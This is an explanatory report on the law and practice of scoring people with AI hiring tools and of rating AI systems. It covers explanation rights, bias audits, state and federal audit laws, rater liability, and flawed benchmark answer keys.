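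With AI, it is harder to identify the reason for a score. Suppose hiring software takes off one point for a career gap or for frequent job changes, but still only one point if an applicant has both. Removing either factor alone would leave that applicant's score unchanged, so a program that tests one factor at a time would report that neither mattered. The program could test combinations, but 30 factors have over a billion of them, so in practice it would have to approximate, and two reasonable methods may give the same person different reasons. A rule for hiring software would have to specify how companies find the reasons and require them to name the applicant's own data ("one year as a manager") rather than something vague like "low similarity to successful employees".

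### The European route

European law gives people rights against automated decisions, whether or not the company behind them resembles a credit bureau. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that this rule didn't apply to it, because it only calculated scores and the lenders made the decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and the company gave her the score and a general outline of the method but called the details a trade secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court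 reasoned, people couldn't get an explanation, because the lender doesn't know how the score works and the bureau, which does, wouldn't have to explain it.

That reasoning would let the warehouse applicant overcome the argument that employers decide and software companies only supply tools. Its weak point is the phrase "draws strongly", because an employer whose recruiters glance at every application can say that the score was one of several considerations, and the applicant would have trouble proving otherwise.

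A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the scoring company must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula isn't enough, but the court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

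Such an explanation would work well for the wrong dates ("with five years as a manager you would have scored 3.5") but badly for the career gap and the job changes, unless the company tested them together. Even a clear explanation does not correct a bad prediction.

### Limits on purpose and on old data

The FCRA's list of permissible purposes would do little to limit the use of a hiring score, because employment is on the list. It does more to keep other scores away from employers. GAO describes a company that scores how likely patients are to take their prescribed medicine, and an employer might want to see those scores.

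The list of permitted purposes controls who receives a report, but AI companies also use people's data without sending it to anyone. A rejected application can help train the model that judges later applicants. A purpose rule for hiring software would have to cover this too, perhaps by letting the company use an application only for the job the person applied for, unless the applicant agrees to other uses. The model would then learn from fewer people, and its predictions might be worse for applicants with unusual careers. Consent may also mean little if applicants think that refusing will hurt their chances.

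Of the credit bureau rules, the time limits on old information would work least well for AI. Suppose a man was arrested but never convicted, and the arrest is now too old to include in a background check. If he spent months in custody, his résumé still has a gap, and a model that marks people down for gaps would in effect penalize him for the arrest. He can't remove the gap without leaving out some of his jobs. Time limits on an applicant's records also won't change what a model learned from old training data, such as ten years of hiring by a company that mostly chose men.

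### Errors that fall on a group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through the same software. Recruiters see 200 of the men but only 130 of the women, because the model penalises career breaks. At the men's rate, 70 more women would have got through, but nobody can say which ones. If a woman penalised for a career break asks for her file, she will find the break recorded correctly and have nothing to dispute. The error shows up only when someone compares the two groups, and no applicant has the data to do that.

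Discrimination law fills some of this gap because it covers practices that harm one group more than others without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used its software and got none of them, and that some rejections came within hours. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent.

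Her ruling of 22 June 2026 took this further under California law. Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, rejecting Workday's argument that it could be liable only if the employers were, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also let applicants from other states use California law, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, may continue arguing that software can infer illness from employment gaps and medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the procedure for adding it. Nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminate, and Workday says they assess only qualifications.

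The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people over 40 have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group, arguing that "there is no evidence" its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority. Workday also says that people in the case described the same rejections and silences from nearly 500 employers that had switched the features off as from the 112 that had switched one on. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

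Workday may be right about many of them. But applicants lack evidence because nobody had to tell them about a score or keep a copy for them. A right to notice and a file would let each person find out whether the software had scored them. These individual rights do not catch group errors, but they would make lawsuits about group errors much easier to bring.

The plaintiffs also wanted Workday's own tests for bias. In May a magistrate judge ruled that the company could withhold testing data that its lawyers had selected and used to give legal advice. The plaintiffs can still get the underlying facts about how the tools performed, according to Epstein Becker Green, but they will have to do their own analysis.

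### How lenders test for discrimination

Lenders have tested their models for decades, and they do it before anyone sues. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a team that does this testing.

The team first checks the model's inputs for any that stand in for race or another protected trait. Some firms keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. For the riskiest models, the team then compares results between groups. Outside mortgages, lenders mostly don't know borrowers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods. If the team finds a gap, it looks for a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap, usually by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and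 pick the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

They do this mainly because government examiners visit and ask to see the work. One vendor said, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation," and a lawyer at a lender worried more about examinations than about lawsuits. Employers face no comparable examinations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, acts almost entirely in response to complaints.

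The people interviewed also described many frustrations. Executives can overrule the testing team, and some firms won't accept any loss of accuracy to narrow a gap. One engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex because that satisfied examiners. Removing one input at a time works poorly on complex models, but many firms avoid newer methods because they fear that using race to fix a model is itself discrimination. Some of the work is writing memos to justify a model the firm has already decided to use. The sample leaves out small lenders, and people who do this job may describe it too favorably.

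The work also depends on who is in office. The CFPB has since removed the ban on disparate impact from its lending regulation, although courts have consistently found that the underlying Act prohibits it.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried testing without examiners. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to hire an independent auditor every year, post the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

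In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found only 18 posted audits and 13 posted notices. That doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Two employers can use the same software and only one of them will need an audit. Data brokers have similar latitude.

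The audits that exist are hard to learn from. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. About 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8, so the law did expose some gaps. But 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose the tool also rejected 30 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 30 were women, the women's pass rate falls to 40 out of 130 and the ratio to 0.62. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they made it for every group, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

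For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 are 16 men and four women. The audit will report a perfect ratio of 1. But if recruiters read only the top 20, women get read at a quarter of the men's rate, a ratio of 0.25.

The city also did little to check whether companies complied. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city mostly waited for complaints, but applicants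 don't complain when they don't know that a tool scored them.

### What the states have done

Colorado passed the most ambitious state law in 2024, and it never took effect. It would have required employers to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI and to assess their systems' risks. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, with the Justice Department on its side, and in May the state replaced it with a narrower law. Epstein Becker Green's survey of state laws shows how varied they are:

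| State | Start date | What it does for job applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, discrimination rules | October 2025 | Applies state discrimination law to automated hiring systems |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Employers must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring |
| Texas | January 2026 | Bans AI tools used with intent to discriminate; unequal results alone don't count |
| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | Disclosure, and a right to opt out with exceptions, when automation replaces human decisions |
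| Colorado, replacement law | January 2027 | Notice and disclosure |
| Connecticut | October 2027 | Employers must name the tool and describe the data it uses |

Most of these laws rely on notice, which is inexpensive and helps people find out that a score exists. Illinois withdrew its draft rules in June 2026 and hasn't settled what its notices must say. Routine inspection did the most to make lenders test, but according to Black and colleagues, it is almost completely absent from recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination.

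California and Connecticut have a partial substitute for inspections. When someone sues a company for discrimination, courts there may consider whether the company tested for bias, which gives companies a reason to test. But a company that wants credit for its tests will have to show them to the court, and Workday has just won the right to keep some of its tests private.

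## Who rates AI systems, and what do the raters owe by law?

A buyer who wants an independent view of an AI system needs an outside rater. The hospital group choosing a medical chatbot in the first section would find several kinds. They differ in who pays them and how much of the system they get to see.

### Who pays, and who gets in

Governments run some AI evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test leading models, sometimes before release. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs the developers' money, but they usually need a developer's agreement to see an unreleased model. They mostly look for dangers to the public, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a hospital would learn little from them about whether a chatbot gets drug doses right.

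METR, a non-profit in California, measures how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own and what risks that creates. Donors fund it, and it says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits.

Artificial Analysis, a commercial benchmarking firm, tests models through the same paid services that customers use and ranks them on intelligence, speed and price. It earns money from subscriptions and private benchmarking. Arena, formerly LMArena, shows members of the public two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a ranking. It also sells evaluation services to developers, including some that it ranks. Neither firm needs permission to rate a released model, but each sees only what a customer would see.

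*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) surveys the firms that audit and certify AI. The big accounting firms now sell AI audits, alongside specialists such as ORCAA, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and BABL AI, which carries out the bias audits that New York City requires. The company under audit normally chooses the auditor, pays the bill and opens its records. Some auditors certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI that covers matters such as who is responsible for oversight and how the company documents its policies. The certificate describes how a company manages AI, though a hospital could easily mistake it for a verdict on the company's chatbot.

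The EU's AI Act adds a more official kind of certifier. Governments designate "notified bodies", public or private, to check certain products against the law. Langenbucher considers Germany's TÜV, best known for inspecting cars and machinery, a likely candidate. The EU was still choosing these bodies when she wrote in May 2026.

Access matters because an outside test may find a problem without finding its cause. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose AI charges more in certain parts of town. An auditor could discover the price gap by submitting made-up applications, but only someone with access to the insurer's systems could see that the model relied on old data from a time when many young drivers lived there. Outside auditors also worry that collecting data from websites without permission could violate the federal anti-hacking law. The raters who see the most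 are therefore usually those the developer pays or has agreed to let in.

### Illinois requires audits

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. From January 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

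The auditor checks whether the company has the framework that the law requires and follows it. Since the company writes the framework, an auditor could truthfully give a good report to a company that makes modest promises and keeps them. The audit probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives one patient after another the wrong dose, because the law counts only harm from a single incident.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience working with experts in the safety of such models. The first requirement may not mean much yet, because Farley and Lansang found no universally accepted standards for auditing AI. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result. The lead auditor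 must sign the report. But the developer can stop the auditor from taking notes or removing copies, and can black out parts of the published report to protect trade secrets or security.

The state also receives the redacted report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version, so officials would have trouble judging whether the auditor did a good job. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the developer pays the fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

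Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. It advises them to consider legal privilege, which Workday used to keep its tests private. A developer that takes this advice seriously has a reason to prefer an auditor who puts little in writing.

### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California signed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

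From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars an auditor from auditing systems it helped to build, or a company in which it has an interest that would compromise its judgment. Someone who had a significant role in the work under audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Reasonable pay from the audited company does not count as a conflict.

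AB 1405 contains no general duty of accuracy, but several of its rules come close. An auditor must use widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, exercise impartial judgment, and tell the state the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It must also list in its report what it could not examine, and keep the evidence for at least ten years. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a 2025 version that also barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The final law omits that ban and does not require auditors to correct mistakes they discover in old reports.

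Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through a state website, and the law protects employees who do so. The state may investigate, and can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or object. Outsiders will rarely have much to report, because the auditor must give its audit report only to the audited company and nobody has to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and complaints about them go to the accountancy board.

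A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Arena's rankings and METR's experiments don't check those controls, so the register doesn't cover raters like these, even though many more people see their results.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status for auditors, called "independent verification organisations", and requires a state agency to publish the criteria for designating them by January 2028. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organisations to accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. Misrepresentation in an audit report is one of the grounds the agency must consider for suspending them.

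According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle whether the developer took reasonable care. This protects injured people when a certificate was issued carelessly, but it gives developers less reason to seek one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects the laws to be a first step towards more required audits.

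Two other states have gone less far. Connecticut will let its consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot. Virginia's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* orders a study of the idea, including whether to license verifiers, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

### Proposals in Washington

The strictest duties on raters are in a bill that Congress has not passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July 2026 they introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee in September.

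The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require very large developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Illinois's auditors check compliance with a framework, but these verifiers would also judge whether the framework is good enough. They would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so that a developer couldn't see a bad report first and press for changes. The lead assessor would have to certify that each report is accurate and leaves out nothing material.

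If new information shows that an earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds, a verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill also forbids verifiers from knowingly making a material misrepresentation.

The main penalty for a bad verifier is losing its licence. This can happen when a model it approved turns out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This rule encourages verifiers to look hard for problems, but also to list every conceivable weakness so that they can point to the list later.

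The bill makes the verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury that it caused by wilful misconduct. The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of emergency drugs and vaccines. If an AI-driven cyberattack destroyed a factory building but hurt nobody, the owner would have no claim against the verifier, however dishonest its report.

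The White House has meanwhile relied on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. To carry it out, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what to check against. The accord puts no legal duty on the auditors.

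In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill. Anthropic said a clause overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the clause.

| | Who must hire a rater | What the rater risks by doing a bad job |
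| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Losing the client; the Act's fines fall on developers |
| California's AB 1405, from January 2029 | Nobody | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| California's SB 813, rules due by January 2028 | Nobody | Suspension or loss of designation |
| FRONTIER Act, not passed | Very large developers, for licensed verifiers | Loss of licence |
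| White House accord, December 2026 | Six companies, by promise | Nothing under the accord |

### What can a company do about an unfair rating?

None of these rules would help a chatbot maker that thinks its score on a public leaderboard is unfair. The FCRA wouldn't either, because it protects individuals and gives companies no right to see a rater's file or dispute a score. The company would usually have to sue for defamation, or for product disparagement, a related claim about false statements that damage sales.

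Both are hard to win. In 1970 *Consumer Reports* said in a review of a Bose loudspeaker that the sound of individual instruments tended to "wander about the room". Bose sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union. The trial judge found that the sound had moved only along the wall between the speakers, and that the engineer who wrote the review must have known it. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). Bose had to show that the engineer knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, and a badly chosen word did not prove that.

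A rater that expresses a judgment also has a First Amendment defence. In 1993 a school district in Jefferson County, Colorado, was selling bonds and had chosen not to hire the rating agency Moody's. During the sale, Moody's published an article anyway, calling the outlook for the district's debt "negative". Buyers cancelled orders, and the district had to offer better terms, which it said cost it $769,000. It sued, arguing that Moody's was punishing it for hiring competitors. In 1999 the Tenth Circuit ruled against the district, holding that the First Amendment protected the phrase "negative outlook" because it was too vague for anyone to prove false.

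The protection is limited, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that calling a statement an opinion doesn't excuse a false fact that it implies. "Unsuitable for medical use" is a judgment much like "negative outlook", but anyone with the test can check "answered 412 of 1,000 questions correctly". If a bug in the rater's software caused a wrong score, the chatbot maker could prove the error by running the test again, as the Equifax plaintiffs did by comparing two versions of a credit score. It would still have to prove that the rater was at fault, and an honest bug would not be enough if courts required the standard from Bose's case.

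Private reports get less legal protection than published ones. In 1976 Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses, told five subscribers that a Vermont builder, Greenmoss, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student working for Dun & Bradstreet had mistaken a former Greenmoss employee's bankruptcy for the builder's. A jury awarded Greenmoss $350,000. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 1985 because a confidential report to five customers was not a matter of public concern, so Greenmoss did not have to meet the standard that Bose had failed to meet. By that reasoning, a rater that sold a confidential assessment of a chatbot to five hospitals might be easier to sue than one that published it. That seems backwards for AI, since other people can spot mistakes in a published rating.

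### The FTC and Dun & Bradstreet

Businesses that find errors in their Dun & Bradstreet reports can't use the FCRA's dispute process. In 2021 the FTC accused the company of giving businesses no clear and reliable way to fix mistakes while selling them CreditBuilder, a product that was supposed to help improve their reports. The agency relied on its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices.

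The settlement, which became final in 2022, required refunds for some customers. It also required Dun & Bradstreet to either investigate items that businesses disputed in their reports, free of charge, or delete them. This gave businesses something close to the right that individuals have had since 1970, but only against one company. In 2025 Dun & Bradstreet agreed to pay $5.7 million over allegations that it had broken the settlement order.

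The FTC could treat an AI rater the same way if, for example, the rater published a poor score, ignored evidence that the score was wrong, and sold the developer a package for improving it. The agency could not normally fine a rater for a first offence of this kind, and its general powers mostly don't cover genuine non-profits such as METR. It would also need evidence of unfair or deceptive conduct, which might not exist if the rater was honest but used poor methods.

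### What can people harmed by a generous rating do?

A developer won't complain about a rating that is too favourable. A patient who gets a wrong dose from the system might want to sue the rater, but she has never dealt with the rater, and American courts have long hesitated to let strangers sue professionals over careless certificates.

The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm certified the books of a rubber importer that was insolvent, and a company that relied on the certificate lent the importer money and lost it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence alone, because he feared claims "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They could still be liable for fraud, or for carelessness gross enough to suggest it.

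Courts have been more favorable to people who suffer physical injuries. Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, slipped on a kitchen floor and hurt herself. In 1969 a California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because the seal implied that someone had taken reasonable care to examine the shoes. The court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, which would have made it pay for injuries from a defective shoe even if it had checked carefully.

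A patient might make the same argument about a certified chatbot. She would have to show that the certificate covered what hurt her, which an ISO 42001 certificate probably wouldn't, and that she or perhaps her hospital had relied on it. She might struggle even to get the audit report.

### Raters paid by the rated

Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until around 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. An issuer that expected a poor grade from one agency could take its business to another.

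The arrangement failed badly with bonds backed by bundled home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

Langenbucher explains that economists expected rating agencies to protect their reputations because a rater with many clients should not risk its good name to please one of them. But the theory assumes that no client is too important to lose and that the public can tell when a rating was bad. AI safety auditing may not meet either condition. If six developers supplied equal shares of an auditor's revenue, losing one would cost it about 17 per cent of that revenue. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless auditor could keep a clean record for years.

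Rules had made matters worse by requiring many investors to hold highly rated bonds, so issuers needed a good grade whether or not anyone believed it. Illinois's audit requirement could create a similar demand for an auditor's signature, though the comparison is imperfect because an Illinois audit describes failures in detail and doesn't have to end in a grade.

The agencies defended their ratings as opinions. When the Justice Department sued Standard & Poor's in 2013, the company also argued that its claims to be independent and objective were "puffery", advertising talk that nobody should rely on. The judge rejected that argument, and the company paid $1.375 billion to settle in 2015. After the crisis, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) more power to supervise the agencies and made them publish how their ratings had performed. Issuers still pay the agencies, and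 Langenbucher notes that the same few firms still dominate the market.

### Liability or accreditation?

In response to the 2008 financial crisis, some American scholars proposed strict liability for rating agencies and similar firms, perhaps up to a cap. Under strict liability, courts wouldn't need to decide what a careful rating involves, and raters would have a strong reason to work that out themselves.

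Langenbucher argues against applying this to AI certifiers. One objection she collects is that raters often can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones. Suppose an auditor certifies ten developers, and one of them is reckless enough to create $50 million in expected claims. If the auditor can't tell which one, it must charge each of the ten an extra $5 million. Where certification is voluntary, some careful developers will decide it isn't worth the money. If four leave, the remaining six must each pay more than $8 million extra. More careful developers may then leave, while the reckless one has the most to gain by staying.

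She also points out that an auditor often isn't best placed to prevent the harm, and that neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors after the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals. AI adds another difficulty because the rules and standards are still changing.

An episode from 2010 supports her caution. Congress removed a rule that had shielded rating agencies from liability for ratings that appear in the documents used to sell bonds. The agencies still had a defence if they had been careful, which made this milder than strict liability, but they refused to let issuers print their ratings. The SEC required printed ratings for certain bonds, so sales of those bonds stalled, and the SEC suspended the requirement within days. If AI auditors also refused to work, Illinois developers would have nobody to hire. But the rating agencies were also testing whether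 regulators would give in.

Langenbucher would rely instead on rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Governments would accredit certifiers and check their independence, as the EU does with notified bodies. Certifiers would publish their testing methods and issue short certificates or scores for individual systems. Each client would have a committee, similar to an audit committee, to deal with the certifier and help lawyers, managers and engineers understand one another.

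Accreditation can give a rater official standing without making it any better. From 1975 the SEC recognised certain rating agencies for use in its own rules, but it did little to supervise them until shortly before the crash. Even so, recognition increased demand for their ratings. Accreditation is therefore worthwhile only if the government inspects the certifiers' work, and officials in Illinois will find that hard to do with reports that developers have blacked out. Strict liability still seems the worse choice for now, but liability for ordinary negligence is a middle course. The California court allowed it in Hanberry's case, and the FRONTIER Act would rule it out for catastrophes.

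### Insurers instead of hired auditors

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a verifier has a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays it. California and the FRONTIER Act ban fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. LawAI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead.

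An auditor who underestimates a risk still gets paid, while an insurer that does so has to pay the claims. The insurer would therefore want an accurate assessment before setting a price, and could refuse to cover a developer that wouldn't let its experts in. It might hire the same specialists who now work for developers, but their employer would then lose money if they were too generous. Investors who paid for bond ratings were in a similar position.

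Insurers compete for customers too, and may cut prices or skip checks to win business. They also set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes on the scale these laws describe. A policy with a $1 billion limit gives the insurer no reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Liability insurance also works only if plaintiffs can win. If courts rarely held developers liable, insurers could charge low premiums and do even less checking.

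The idea looks stronger for smaller, more common harms, such as wrong doses from a medical chatbot. Hospitals and doctors already carry malpractice insurance, and their insurers have long records of what medical mistakes cost. An insurer could ask for an independent test of the chatbot before covering a hospital that uses it, and raise the price if patients started to get hurt.

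## How do ratings of AI systems go wrong?

An insurer that asks for an independent test of a medical chatbot will usually get a score, such as 78 per cent, and a hospital that looks the chatbot up on a public leaderboard will get one too. Producing a score takes several steps, and since 2025 researchers have documented serious mistakes at nearly every one.

### How a score is made

Suppose a firm wants to test a chatbot on 1,000 questions about medicines. It needs the questions and an answer key. (Most coding benchmarks have no key and instead run the model's code through automatic tests.) The firm then picks a version of the chatbot and its settings, such as how long an answer may be and whether the chatbot may search the web. A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers, but for open questions the firm will usually have a second AI model decide whether each answer matches the key.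 The firm averages the results, often over several runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It may combine the average with scores from other tests, and finally somebody decides which scores to publish.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine tests. One of them, HLE-Diamond, counts for 10 per cent of the index, so a mistake that lowers a model's score on that test by ten points lowers its overall rating by only one point, which is easy to miss.

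### Wrong answers in the key

HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark so hard that the leading models of the time failed nearly all of its questions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed the 2,500 questions, competing for a prize pool of $500,000. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong. Experts then reviewed it, but they didn't have to verify the question writer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

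FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found some of them puzzling. It asked experts to check the answer key. About 29 per cent of the answers conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

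One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the pharmacy standard as saying that staff should use an ampoule immediately and that the one-hour limit applies only to single-dose vials. A chatbot that gave this more cautious answer would have been marked wrong.

Accepting only questions that the models get wrong explains much of this. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. If the models correctly answer 80 per cent of the other 950, 190 of those are accepted. All 50 questions with wrong keys are accepted too, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the author, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The final exam then has 240 questions, and 21 per cent of them have wrong keys, compared with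 5 per cent of the submissions. If the models can answer 90 per cent of the sound questions, that share rises to 34 per cent, so this way of choosing questions works less well as models improve.

The exam's organisers checked the biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 per cent when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, which explains part of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's.

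Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam for *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some of the repaired questions had only a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the cleaned exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose models were among those tested. They also used AI models to help find and repair the errors, which could have shifted the answer key towards answers that models tend to give. But every model gained, and their order stayed the same. The errors would have mattered little to a buyer comparing two models, but they would have misled one who wanted to know how often a model was right.

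Even careful evaluators can have errors in their answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra's answers were right in all of those cases. If three of these errors had gone uncorrected, the paper would have reported four failures instead of one, and a score of 92 per cent instead of 98. When a model gets nearly every question right, errors in the answer key can account for most of its apparent failures.

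### Tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks have the same trouble with their automatic tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a description of a problem in a real open-source project and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 because an older one had too many unfair problems. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

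OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified less than two years after releasing it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4 per cent). One hidden test worked only if the model's code contained a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. Another problem described one bug, but its tests checked for three.

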